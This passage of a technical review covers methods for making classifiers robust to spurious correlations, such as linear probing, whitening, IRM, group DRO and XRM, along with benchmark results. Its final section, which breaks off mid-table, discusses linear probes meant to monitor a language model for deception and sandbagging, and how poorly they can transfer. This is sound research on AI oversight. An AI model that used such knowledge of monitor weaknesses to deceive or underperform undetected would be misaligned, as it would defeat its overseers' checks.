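Suppose, for example, that the right answer is x₁ + x₂ and a model computes v·(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where v is the last layer. Pretraining has already found the right feature, b₁ = b₂ = 1, but x₂ is 0 in all the new training data. Linear probing sets v to 1, which is correct for every input. Fine-tuning changes b₁ as well as v, but not b₂, because b₂ doesn't affect the training loss.

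If v starts at 0, gradient descent on the squared error with very small steps ends at v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. Their product is 1, so the model fits the training data perfectly, but its response to x₂ is 0.79 instead of 1. If v starts at 2, the response to x₂ is 1.82. Starting from the linear-probing solution avoids the problem in this example because the model already fits the training data, so gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

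Kumar and colleagues compared the methods on ten test sets that differed from the training data, for example, photographs instead of sketches. The table shows average accuracy (%).

| Method | New data like the training data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted test sets and lost on the two that closely resemble the original data. When Kumar and colleagues used a weaker pretrained network, linear probing also lost on one of those eight, with 66% accuracy against 71% for fine-tuning.

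These experiments are good evidence that fine-tuning can damage useful features. They do not show that a linear layer will use the core feature when a spurious one also fits the training data, because none of them involved a known feature that points to the wrong label in a minority group.

### Linear classifiers fitted to biased data

On Waterbirds, a linear layer fitted to biased data relies heavily on the background. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2023) fitted linear classifiers to the unchanged features of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Worst-group accuracy was 60.2% with the biased training set and 82.9% with about the same number of images split equally between land and water backgrounds. The features therefore contained enough information to classify the birds much better, but the classifier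 fitted to biased data did not use it.

The 60.2% is also lower than most published results for ERM that trains the whole network. The set-ups differ, and Darbinyan and colleagues did not penalize the weights, but the comparison gives no reason to think linear probing alone prevents reliance on the background.

Removing background information from the features is also difficult. Darbinyan and colleagues ranked the network's 2,048 features by how much more they depended on the bird's pixels than on the background's. Keeping only the top 100 raised worst-group accuracy to 67.7%. They then used background labels to train a linear transformation that separates information about the bird from information about the background. A classifier using only the bird part reached 78.7%. Many of the original features must therefore mix the two kinds of information.

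Training on the target data does not necessarily make the background harder to read from the features. Izmailov and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and fitted a linear classifier to predict the background instead of the bird. The classifier's worst-group accuracy was 91.4%, about as high as the best figures for predicting the bird with this network.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why refitting the last layer had sometimes seemed to help even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. They first suspected neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class move towards the class average. Majority examples would dominate that average, but held-out examples would not have collapsed, so refitting on them might produce a more robust max-margin classifier.

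The evidence did not support this explanation. Hill and colleagues found no clear sign of collapse on four standard datasets, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The refitted layer had not reached the max-margin classifier after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's smallest margin was also a poor predictor of accuracy on that group, with a correlation of about 0.28 on Waterbirds and close to zero on CivilComments.

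They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training set and the held-out set. To make the comparison fair, they gave ERM the held-out examples as extra training data. Refitting clearly beat ERM only when the held-out set was more balanced than the training set. Refitting's accuracy was also close to that of a whole network trained at the held-out set's ratio, and the two accuracies had a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

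The benefit of refitting therefore comes mainly from the balance of the data. Restricting refitting to the linear layer helps because a small balanced set is enough to fit it. Hill and colleagues similarly attribute AFR's success to the extra weight it puts on poorly predicted examples, which makes the held-out set effectively more balanced.

### When the core feature is noisier

Balanced data may not be enough if the core feature predicts the label less reliably than the spurious feature does. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, analyse this case with a two-layer linear network trained to predict a number. The core feature differs from the label by noise with variance c², and the spurious feature differs from it by independent noise with variance s². The lowest training error comes from combining them with these weights:

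weight on core feature = s² / (c² + s²)

weight on spurious feature = c² / (c² + s²)

If c = 1 and s = 2, the core feature gets a weight of 0.8 and the spurious feature 0.2. Swapping the noise levels swaps the weights.

Suppose the network has compressed this combination into a single internal feature, so that refitting can only rescale it. To restore the core feature to full strength, the new last layer has to multiply by 1/0.8 = 1.25 in the first case, which gives the spurious feature a weight of 0.25. With the noise levels swapped, it has to multiply by 5, which gives the spurious feature a weight of 4. The spurious feature is pure noise in the test environment, so a weight of 4 adds large errors. A smaller multiplier reduces these errors but gives the core feature too little weight.

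Ye and colleagues prove that when c is less than s, the test error after refitting approaches at most 1 + c²/s² times the best possible error, or 1.25 times when c = 1 and s = 2. When c is greater than s, they prove a lower bound showing that the error can be many times the best possible.

They tested this on Waterbirds by flipping labels so that the bird disagreed with the label more often, while the background still disagreed with it in 5% of training images. The test labels stayed correct. Refitting the last layer of an ERM network gave a worst-group accuracy of 95.0% with no added noise and 87.6% with 10% noise. The second figure was 5.5 points worse than refitting the last layer of the pretrained network without fine-tuning it on Waterbirds. The groups in this experiment depend only on the background, so these accuracies can't be compared with other Waterbirds results.

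The proposed remedy, Freeze then Train, keeps some features fixed during training on the labels. It uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the pretrained network's features vary most. It then freezes the leading directions, which make up a quarter of the final features, and trains the rest with ERM. After refitting on balanced data, worst-group accuracy was 94.5% without added noise and 92.4% with 10% noise.

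### Whitening the features

Without balanced data, one option is to rescale the features before fitting the linear layer. The max-margin classifier favors large-scale features because it can use them with only small weights. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) describe this advantage exactly and use whitening to remove it.

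Suppose every feature has an average of zero. The covariance matrix of the features has eigenvectors, which are directions in which the data are uncorrelated with each other, and eigenvalues λₖ, which are the variances along those directions. Let xₖ be an example's position along direction k, and let wₖ be the classifier's weight on it. Whitening divides each position by its standard deviation, and the weight changes to match:

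zₖ = xₖ / √λₖ and vₖ = √λₖ · wₖ

The square roots cancel in the product, so the score is the same in either form: Σ wₖxₖ = Σ vₖzₖ. The number vₖ is the change in the score for each standard deviation along direction k. Since wₖ² = vₖ²/λₖ, the max-margin problem becomes

minimise Σ vₖ²/λₖ subject to y·Σ vₖzₖ ≥ 1 for every training example

With eigenvalues of 25 and 1, a change of 1 in the score per standard deviation adds 1/25 = 0.04 to this sum along the first direction and 1 along the second. Minimizing the sum therefore favors the high-variance direction, which adds 25 times less for the same change in score. A fixed penalty on the weights also favors this direction, so the argument holds even if the classifier does not reach the max-margin solution.

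If the classifier is fitted to the whitened data instead, the quantity to minimise is Σ vₖ², and both directions cost the same. This sum also equals the mean squared margin. The whitened coordinates are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, so Σ vₖ² is the variance of the score. The average score is zero, so its variance is its mean square, and multiplying a score by a label of +1 or −1 does not change its square. (With n examples, the usual definition of variance adds a factor of n/(n − 1).)

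Fitting a max-margin classifier to whitened data therefore means choosing the classifier with the smallest mean squared margin among those whose margins are all at least 1. If some classifier gives every example a margin of exactly 1, it is the solution. This connects whitening to the equal-margin theorem of Puli and colleagues. Holstege and colleagues also show that, for a linear model, spectral decoupling with a target score of zero is the same as logistic regression on whitened data with an ordinary weight penalty.

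An invented dataset with two equally common labels illustrates the effect of whitening. The positions below are in standard deviations and are positive when they point to the correct label.

| Share of training examples | Direction 1 (variance 25) | Direction 2 (variance 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1/3 | 1 |
| 10% | 3 | −1 |

Both classifiers in the next table have perfect training accuracy and a smallest margin of 1. The last two rows show what happens if one direction's relation to the label reverses in a new environment.

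| | Max-margin, original data | Max-margin, whitened data |
|---|---|---|
| v₁, v₂ | 2.21, 0.26 | 0.60, 0.80 |
| Σ vₖ²/λₖ | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Mean squared margin | 4.94 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy if direction 1 reverses | 0% | 90% |
| Accuracy if direction 2 reverses | 100% | 10% |

Whitening helps greatly when the spurious direction has high variance and does great harm when it has low variance. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the high-variance features are spurious. This assumption is plausible on Waterbirds. Darbinyan and colleagues found that the leading principal components of pretrained features usually contain spurious features, and a linear classifier that used only the top 20 components had a worst-group accuracy of 51.3%.

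Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on networks already fine-tuned on each dataset. They fitted a new last layer to the biased training data and balanced the classes but not the groups. On Waterbirds, whitening gave worst-group accuracy 13.5 points higher than unchanged features and 23.6 points higher than standardisation, which scales each feature separately but leaves the correlations between them. It also gave a significant improvement on CelebA.

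Whitening did not significantly change worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI. It made the classifier rely on lower-variance directions, but these were no better for the worst group. The negation words may not correspond to a high-variance direction in BERT's features. Whitening before DFR or AFR also improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but not significantly on the other two datasets.

The number of dimensions matters too. Holstege and colleagues prove that whitening leaves all the weight on the core feature in Puli and colleagues' linear example when there are fewer dimensions than training examples. When the two numbers are nearly equal, whitening greatly inflates directions that had almost no variance, and the classifier can use them to memorise examples. To limit this, Holstege and colleagues adjust the estimated eigenvalues before whitening.

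When there are more dimensions than examples, unadjusted whitening gives the smallest-norm classifier with equal margins. In the earlier case with 1,000 examples and 5,000 dimensions, that classifier relied mainly on the spurious feature. Holstege and colleagues prove a more favourable result for when dimensions outnumber examples, but they assume the total noise in each example stays fixed as the dataset grows. The last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, so this problem does not arise on the standard benchmark.

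### Classifiers on earlier layers

A linear classifier can also use features from an earlier layer. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) froze publicly available networks and fitted a linear classifier to the output of each layer. They chose the best layer using validation data from the shifted environment.

When they also fitted the classifiers to data from that environment, the best intermediate layer of a ResNet beat the last layer's features by 16.8 points on Colored MNIST and by 6.3 points on the worst group of MultiCelebA, a variant of CelebA. For vision transformers, the differences on three datasets ranged from −0.2 to +1.3 points. A poor result from refitting the last layer of a ResNet therefore does not prove that the network failed to learn the core feature.

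Earlier layers also helped when Uselis and Oh fitted the classifiers only to the original training data. The gain over the last layer was about 20 points on CelebA and 7 on Colored MNIST. This is some of the best evidence that a linear classifier can become more robust without being fitted to balanced data. Choosing the layer still requires validation examples from the new environment.

Uselis and Oh's analysis suggests that intermediate features change less between environments. They mention neural collapse as one reason the last layer's features might transfer badly, but Hill and colleagues' measurements make this explanation less likely for networks trained for the usual time on the standard benchmarks.

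### Mixup

Mixup imposes a different kind of linearity. It leaves the whole network free to train but asks its predictions to change linearly between training examples. For two examples (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) and a random number t between 0 and 1, the network trains on the blend

x = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₂, with label y = t·y₁ + (1 − t)·y₂

A blend of 70% waterbird and 30% landbird, for example, has a label that is 70% "waterbird".

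Mixup does not by itself weaken a spurious correlation. If the background agrees with the label in 95% of images, it agrees in both images of about 90% of random pairs (0.95²). When mixup blends such a pair, it blends the backgrounds in the same proportion as the labels, so the background still predicts the blended label exactly. A network that responds linearly to the background alone would satisfy mixup's constraint on all these pairs.

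Izmailov and colleagues trained networks with mixup, random crops and flips, then refitted the last layer on balanced data. Mixup helped on Waterbirds and CelebA. But on FMOW, a set of satellite images grouped by world region, worst-group accuracy was 30%, compared with 42% for a network trained on unaltered images. They suggest that blending such detailed images makes training too difficult. Because they refitted the last layer, these results measure the quality of the features, not whether mixup alone would stop a classifier from using the background.

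The choice of which images to pair may matter more than the linearity. The logit-correction method includes a step that blends minority and majority images with the same label. The spurious feature varies within each pair while the label stays fixed, so the blends weaken the correlation. This step improved minority accuracy even without the logit correction.

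## What must a training method be told about the spurious feature?

Suppose a training set records two features of each image, A and B, and both match the label every time. A could be the bird (the core feature) and B the background (the spurious one), or the reverse. The training data are the same in either case, so any loss computed on them is also the same. A method that picks the core feature in one case will therefore pick the spurious feature in the other, and more images from the same source would not help. To solve this identification problem, a method needs either an assumption about spurious features or information from outside the dataset.

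A method that assumes the more predictive feature is the core one can select the spurious feature instead. On Colored MNIST, it would choose the colour, which is right 85% of the time in training, over the digit, which is right 75% of the time. The assumption does hold on Waterbirds, where the bird matches the label in every training image and the background matches it in 95%.

The methods covered so far make other assumptions, and each has a known weakness.

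| Assumption | Methods that use it | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Networks learn the spurious feature first | Learning from Failure, JTT, SPARE | Weighting by a biased network did harm on Colored MNIST once 10% of images conflicted with the colour |
| The spurious feature has high variance | Whitening | No significant change on MultiNLI |
| Relying on the spurious feature makes margins unequal | Margin-control losses | A core feature that is faint in some images also makes margins unequal |

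The alternative is to give the training method more information, such as where each example came from or which group it belongs to.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Researchers often have information about environments and discard it. *Invariant Risk Minimization* points out that the digits behind MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, but the dataset's creators shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. If cows stand on grass in 80% of the photographs from one country and 90% of those from another, the difference is a sign that grass is a spurious feature, but pooling the photographs hides that difference.

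The paper's first example has a target Y and two features. X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of it:

Y = X₁ + noise of variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1

X₁ also has variance σ², which differs between environments. The best linear prediction from both features is

Y ≈ X₁/(σ² + 1) + X₂·σ²/(σ² + 1)

The weights on X₁ and X₂ are 0.09 and 0.91 when σ² is 10, and 0.05 and 0.95 when σ² is 20. A prediction from X₁ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both environments, so X₁ is the core feature. Minimising the loss in the worst environment would not find this solution. The paper proves that this method amounts to minimising some weighted average of the environments' losses, and here every such average favours X₂.

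Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) instead looks for features on which the same classifier is the best one in every training environment:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best classifier on Φ in every environment e

Φ is the part of the model that computes the features, w is the classifier on top, and Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. This problem is hard to solve directly, so the practical version replaces the constraint with a penalty:

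loss = Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ·(slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²]

Now Φ outputs the score itself and the classifier w is fixed at 1. The slope shows whether multiplying all the scores by slightly more or less than 1 would lower the loss in that environment. If w could vary, training could push the penalty towards zero by shrinking Φ and enlarging w, without changing any prediction.

In Colored MNIST, the best classifier that uses only colour assigns a probability of 0.85 to the label that the colour indicates, which is a score of 1.73. But colour is right 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, so larger scores would reduce the loss in the first and smaller scores would reduce it in the second. The penalty, which is the sum of the two squared slopes, is 0.015. A classifier that uses only the digit has a score of 1.10, which is the best score in both environments,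 so its penalty is zero. Its total loss before the penalty is 1.12, compared with 0.85 for colour. The full objective is therefore lower for the digit classifier than for this colour classifier only if λ is above about 19.

In simulations that extended the X₁ and X₂ example to ten dimensions each, with three environments, IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ERM in every condition, usually by orders of magnitude.

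### When environments are too few

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that if the features are linear, IRM finds the best classifier that ignores the spurious features only when there are more training environments than spurious dimensions. In the paper's model, the core features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the average values of the spurious features change between environments. The analysis assumes unlimited data, so this limit comes from the objective and not from sampling error.

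With fewer environments, some combination of spurious features can look stable. The table gives invented average values for two spurious features. A value is positive when the feature points to the correct label. Each feature also has independent noise of variance 1.

| Environment | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Training 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| New | −1.5 | −1.0 | −2.5 |

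Neither feature is stable, but their sum has the same relation to the label in both training environments, so a classifier that uses the sum satisfies IRM's constraint. This classifier is right 96% of the time in training, compared with 93% for one that uses a core feature with an average of 1.5 and the same noise. In the new environment, the classifier that uses the sum is right 4% of the time. A third training environment where the sum had a different relation to the label would rule this classifier out, but photographs may have far more spurious features than a researcher has environments.

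With nonlinear features, adding more training environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that ignores the spurious features near the training data and uses them everywhere else. With 1,000 spurious dimensions, it can differ from the ideal model on fewer than one training input in 10 trillion, so its penalty is tiny. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like an ERM-trained model on almost every input, and if the correlations there are strongly reversed, it can be wrong more than 97% of the time. The proof shows that the penalised objective barely distinguishes this model from the ideal one, but not that training would find it.

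*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* gives a simple case in which IRM chooses an invariant predictor that does worse in new environments, because the choice depends on training loss. It also notes that a predictor can be exactly invariant in theory but not on a finite sample.

### Gradients that agree across environments

Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning explanations that are hard to vary*, use environments to filter the gradient. Their example is two second-hand books of chess puzzles. A previous owner has drawn arrows showing the answers in one book and written out the solutions in the other. A student could solve every puzzle in both books by learning to read the two kinds of marking, but would need to learn chess to solve the puzzles in a third book.

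Ordinary training averages the gradients from all environments, so it learns spurious features that are each found in only one environment. The AND-mask, proposed by Parascandolo and colleagues, updates a weight only if its gradient has the same sign in enough environments. With ten environments and a threshold of 0.8, at least nine signs must match. If the signs were random, as they might be for details that help only to memorise particular examples, about 2% of weights would be updated. With only two environments, random signs match half the time, so the filter is weak.

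The AND-mask stopped a network from fitting CIFAR-10 images with random labels, which have no shared pattern to learn. It also improved generalisation to new levels of a video game.

The rule suits problems like the chess books, where each environment has its own shortcut, better than problems where the same shortcut works in every training environment but varies in strength. On Colored MNIST, the gradients from both environments at first increase the weight on colour. In a linear classifier that adds the evidence from colour and digit, the gradients for that weight take opposite signs only once colour contributes about 1.39 to the score, the right amount for a cue that is correct 80% of the time. The digit contributes about 1.10, so the classifier still follows colour whenever the two conflict. A later variant, *SAND-mask* (2021), also shrinks an update when the size of the gradient differs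 between environments, which should slow the learning of colour here.

### Models that fit every training example

Environment labels may be of no use to a model that fits all its training data. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove this for linear classifiers with more dimensions than examples. Each input in their model is

x = y·μ_core + y·θ·μ_spurious + noise

The two features lie along directions at right angles to each other. The number θ is the strength of the spurious correlation, which can be anywhere from −1 to 1 in a new environment. It is 1 in the first training environment and might be 0 in the second. They prove that there are versions of this problem in which all of the following hold, each with a probability of at least 99%:

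- A two-stage algorithm that knows the environments finds a classifier whose error is as small as desired for every θ.
- A simple average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, classifies every training example correctly.
- Any method whose classifier gives every training example more than a certain small margin has an error of at least 50% for some θ.

A classifier that uses only the core feature would also fit all the training data, but no method can reliably distinguish this good solution from the bad ones that fit equally well.

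In the proof, predictions depend almost entirely on the part of the weights built from the training inputs. That part is a sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label and a coefficient. In very high dimensions, the noise in different examples barely overlaps, so an example's margin depends mostly on its own coefficient. Positive margins therefore require positive coefficients. But every example from the first environment contains a copy of the spurious direction, and with positive coefficients these copies add up. To cancel them, the classifier would need negative coefficients on some examples, which it would then misclassify.

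This result covers every method that fits the data with some margin, including IRM when it does, whereas earlier results of this kind covered particular methods, such as the max-margin classifier. In simulations by Wald and colleagues, several popular methods for removing spurious features fit all the training data.

The theorem describes what can happen in some datasets under fairly specific conditions. It requires the spurious signal to be sufficiently stronger than the core signal, unless one environment is very small or the margin is large. With 1,000 examples from each environment, it also does not apply if the correlation is clearly reversed in the second environment (θ below about −0.01).

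### Group labels and group DRO

Group labels are more specific than environment labels, because they give the value of the spurious feature in every example. Group DRO uses them to minimise the largest of the groups' average losses. It keeps a weight q for each group and, after drawing an example from group g, makes two updates:

q_g ← q_g · e^(η·loss), after which all the weights are rescaled to add up to 1

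parameters ← parameters − step size · q_g · gradient

Suppose four groups start with equal weights, three have a loss of 0.1 and the fourth has a loss of 2.1. With η = 0.01, after 100 examples from each group the fourth group has 71% of the weight. As its loss falls, its share of the weight stops growing.

Group DRO can fail when an overparameterised network fits every group, because all the losses are then close to zero and the largest is no more informative than the average. Sagawa and colleagues found that the method worked well only when they prevented this, either with a very strong penalty on the weights or by stopping training early. The table gives worst-group test accuracy (%).

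| Dataset | Regularisation | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 |

The strong penalty was 10,000 times the usual one on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. It made ERM worse because a model that cannot fit all the training data minimises its average loss by fitting the smallest groups poorly. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy was only 35.7% even on the training data, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. A stronger penalty did not help BERT on MultiNLI.

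Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues allowed for this by adding C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5% with this kind of adjustment.

A simpler way to use group labels is to sample every group equally often throughout training. In the same study, this reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI it reached 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4% and group DRO's 77.7%. Equal sampling does not adjust for some groups being harder to fit than others.

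### Environments inferred from mistakes

Pezeshki and colleagues designed XRM to produce the missing labels. It is meant to avoid a problem with methods like JTT, whose results depend on when the first stage of training stops. On Waterbirds, an earlier method of finding groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 79% when the researchers stopped its first stage at exactly the right time and 68% when they did not.

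XRM trains two networks, each on a random half of the data, and makes both of them more biased as training goes on. At each step, every example has a chance of having its label replaced by the prediction of the network that did not train on it. With k classes and a predicted probability of p, the chance is

(p − 1/k) · k/(k − 1)

For two classes, this is 0 when p is 0.5 and 0.8 when p is 0.9. A network that relies on the background confidently classifies a waterbird on land as a landbird, so the other network starts to learn "landbird" as that image's label. XRM chooses its own settings by the number of labels that end up changed. Finally, it puts each example that either network misclassifies into one environment and the rest into a second, and group DRO or another method trains on these two environments.

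The table shows group DRO's worst-group accuracy (%), averaged over ten runs. In the first column, it used the class labels as groups.

| Dataset | Classes only | Human labels | XRM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 71.7 | 88.0 | 86.1 |
| CelebA | 67.8 | 88.7 | 88.5 |
| MultiNLI | 68.9 | 75.3 | 72.8 |
| CivilComments | 65.5 | 73.7 | 70.1 |
| MetaShift | 75.4 | 81.8 | 78.8 |
| ImageNetBG | 78.4 | 77.6 | 75.5 |
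| Colored MNIST | 10.0 | 10.2 | 69.5 |

XRM's labels gave a higher average than human labels over seven datasets (77.3% against 70.8%), but only because of Colored MNIST. Without it, human labels were about two points ahead. The human labels for Colored MNIST were the two original environments. Colour is the better predictor in both, so minimising the worse of their two losses still favours colour. XRM instead separated the images whose colour contradicts the label, which is what group DRO needs.

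XRM still assumes that networks learn the spurious feature early and use it confidently. If the colour were the core feature and the digit the spurious one, the images and labels could be the same. XRM would then produce the same environments, which would lead group DRO to rely on the wrong feature.

### Group labels in the validation data

Many methods that train without group labels still use them to choose settings, such as when to stop training the first network in JTT. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how much this matters using SubpopBench, a benchmark of 20 methods and 12 datasets. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings and ran the best one with three random seeds. When the validation data had no group labels, they chose the settings by accuracy on the worst class. When the training data had none, methods that need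 groups used classes instead.

The figures below are worst-group accuracies (%), averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI.

| Method | No group labels | Validation only | Training and validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.1 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| Focal loss | 63.2 | 65.5 | 65.5 |
| Mixup | 67.0 | 67.7 | 67.7 |
| JTT | 58.9 | 67.4 | 68.9 |
| Fixed weights that balance the groups | 66.3 | 72.9 | 79.5 |
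| Group DRO | 66.8 | 72.6 | 78.6 |
| Refitting the last layer (DFR) | 72.7 | 76.4 | 79.9 |

Focal loss was never more than about half a point better than ERM. Mixup's advantage came mostly from Waterbirds, where without group labels it scored 77.5% to ERM's 69.1%, and it made almost no difference on CelebA. JTT was 2.5 points better than ERM when group labels were available for validation and 5 points worse when they weren't. IRM, which Yang and colleagues tested only with group information for training, averaged 66.1%, about the same as ERM.

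Fixed weights did as well as group DRO overall, so simple balancing captures most of the value of group labels. With full group labels, however, fixed weights scored higher than group DRO on Waterbirds (86.9% vs. 78.6%) but lower on MultiNLI (68.8% vs. 76.0%).

These scores are also well below some reported in the methods' original papers. JTT reached 71% to 72% on Waterbirds, compared with 86.7% in its original paper. A search of 16 random settings may have missed the narrow range that suits JTT, but someone applying it to a new problem would have the same trouble finding that range.

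Yang and colleagues conclude that validation group labels may be unnecessary, because removing them reduced average performance across all methods and datasets by less than 2 points. The drop was much larger for some methods on the four datasets above, at 5.8 points for group DRO and 8.5 for JTT. The benchmark's overall averages also include some figures that are not worst-group accuracies. For ERM on CXRMultisite, a chest X-ray dataset, the overall table lists 50.1%, but the detailed table lists a worst-group accuracy of 0.0%.

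Their advice on how to choose a model without group labels is better supported. On six datasets, they compared several rules for deciding when to stop training with the best possible choice. Worst-group accuracy averaged 1.8 points below the best possible when they stopped at the highest worst-class accuracy, and 15.0 points below when they stopped at the highest overall accuracy. With overall accuracy, the gap was 18.6 points on CelebA and 30.9 on CheXpert, another chest X-ray dataset. They also cite Idrissi and colleagues, who found a drop of more than 20% from choosing models by average accuracy.

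Worst-class accuracy probably works well because the worst group often belongs to a rare class, as blond men do in CelebA. On MetaShift, which has a spurious correlation but no marked class imbalance, the two rules lost similar amounts, 1.5 and 1.9 points. If the classes are balanced and the shortcut affects them equally, worst-class accuracy does little to reveal a model's reliance on the shortcut.

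Whether a method improves on ERM also depends on the measure. On CelebA, with group labels used only for validation, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 57.6% to 86.3%, but precision (the share of predictions of a class that are correct) on the class where it was lowest fell from 76.3% to 61.0%. In a medical test, a drop like this could mean many more false alarms.

Group labels also cannot help with groups missing from the training data. Yang and colleagues found that balanced training of the last layer on top of ordinary features raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets dominated by spurious correlations and by 11.9 points on those dominated by class imbalance. But it lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.4 points where the test data contained new kinds of examples.

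### More than one spurious feature

Training with labels for one spurious feature can make a model rely more on a second one. Suppose that, in 100 training images, the background and a nearby object both match the class label in 90, only the object matches in 5, and only the background matches in the other 5. Each cue is then right 95% of the time.

A researcher who knows only about the background gives the 5 images with a misleading background the same total weight as the other 95. The background's weighted accuracy falls to 50%, so it is useless on its own. But the object predicts the label correctly in all 5 of the images that gained weight, so its weighted accuracy rises from 95% to 97.4%. Training on the images where the object is misleading could reduce the model's reliance on it, but those images now have 2.6% of the weight instead of 5%.

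SPARE's developers gave a similar explanation for JTT's low worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, which has these two spurious features.

Balancing every combination of cues would solve the problem in principle, but the number of groups doubles with each two-valued cue, so two labels and five cues make 64 groups. The rarest groups also become very small. If Waterbirds had a second cue, independent of the background and also wrong 5% of the time, only about 3 of its 1,113 waterbirds would have both cues wrong. Sagawa and colleagues report that group DRO can maintain high worst-group accuracy when the groups are imperfectly specified, but it still needs some training examples on which each shortcut fails.

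## Do these findings hold for language models?

BERT is much smaller than the language models that have replaced it, which learned to recognise many features of text during pretraining. If two of those features fit the labels in a new dataset equally well, the model can already use either, and its inductive bias determines which one it uses.

### Feature strength

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to distinguish Spanish code from English prose. Either the language or the presence of code was enough to separate the two classes perfectly. On Spanish prose and English code, where the two features conflict, the model classified passages by language.

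The researchers repeated this with 37 features, including tone, hedging, lying and text in capitals, which gave 663 usable pairs. For each pair, they averaged the model's log-odds in favour of one feature over the other on the conflicting passages. They then gave each feature a single number, its strength, choosing the numbers by least squares so that

log-odds in favour of A over B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

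The strengths are estimated from pairwise results, much like chess ratings. Strengths estimated with one pair left out predicted the winner of that pair 92.4% of the time for fine-tuned models and 96.5% for linear probes.

Language and leetspeak (such as writing "3" for "e") were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. If the lies in the training data also differ from the honest passages in style, a classifier meant to detect lies could therefore easily learn the style instead.

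For probes, a short calculation explains the ranking. Suppose feature A shifts a passage's average activation by +a or −a, and feature B shifts it by +b or −b, where a and b are vectors. In training the two always agree, so the class averages are a + b and −(a + b), and a strongly regularised probe points roughly along a + b. A conflicting passage has an activation of a − b, which gets the score

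(a + b)·(a − b) = ‖a‖² − ‖b‖²

The probe relies on whichever feature shifts the activations more, much as the max-margin classifier favours high-variance directions. This pattern is weaker in fine-tuning. For example, planted words and phrases influenced fine-tuning far more than their effect on the activations would suggest.

One remedy, describing the intended feature in the prompt, has no equivalent for an ordinary image classifier. During fine-tuning, this usually moved the model towards the named feature, and with a 27-billion-parameter model it worked even when that feature was lying. It barely affected probes, because the description changed the model's answer without much changing how the model represented the passage.

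The researchers also tried adding examples that break the correlation. In the code example, this could mean adding English code, labelled as code, and keeping Spanish prose for testing. With such examples added, the model classified the missing combination correctly in 69% of cases across all pairs. It consistently failed when the spurious feature was stronger by more than about 12.7 units of log-odds, and most of these failures involved safety-related features such as lying.

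AI agents ran most of these experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researcher who wrote up the results thought at least one conclusion was probably wrong, but was about 80% confident that the overall account was right.

### Probes that detect deception

Developers may want to use linear probes to monitor a language model for deception, since a probe takes little compute to run and requires no change to the model. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested how well such probes transfer to new situations. They trained probes on role-play scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded honestly or deceptively, then tested them on three other datasets. Two concern lies about insider trading, and the third concerns sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance.

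They first found the 100 principal components along which the role-play activations varied most, then used a greedy search to choose a subset. Each step added the component that most improved a probe's AUROC on labelled examples from the target dataset, and the search stopped when no component improved it by more than 0.001. The search chose only which components the probe could use, and the probe's weights always came from the role-play data. The search selected between 8 and 15 components on average, depending on the dataset.

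The table gives AUROC on the two datasets where the original probe transferred poorly. Chance is 0.5.

| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
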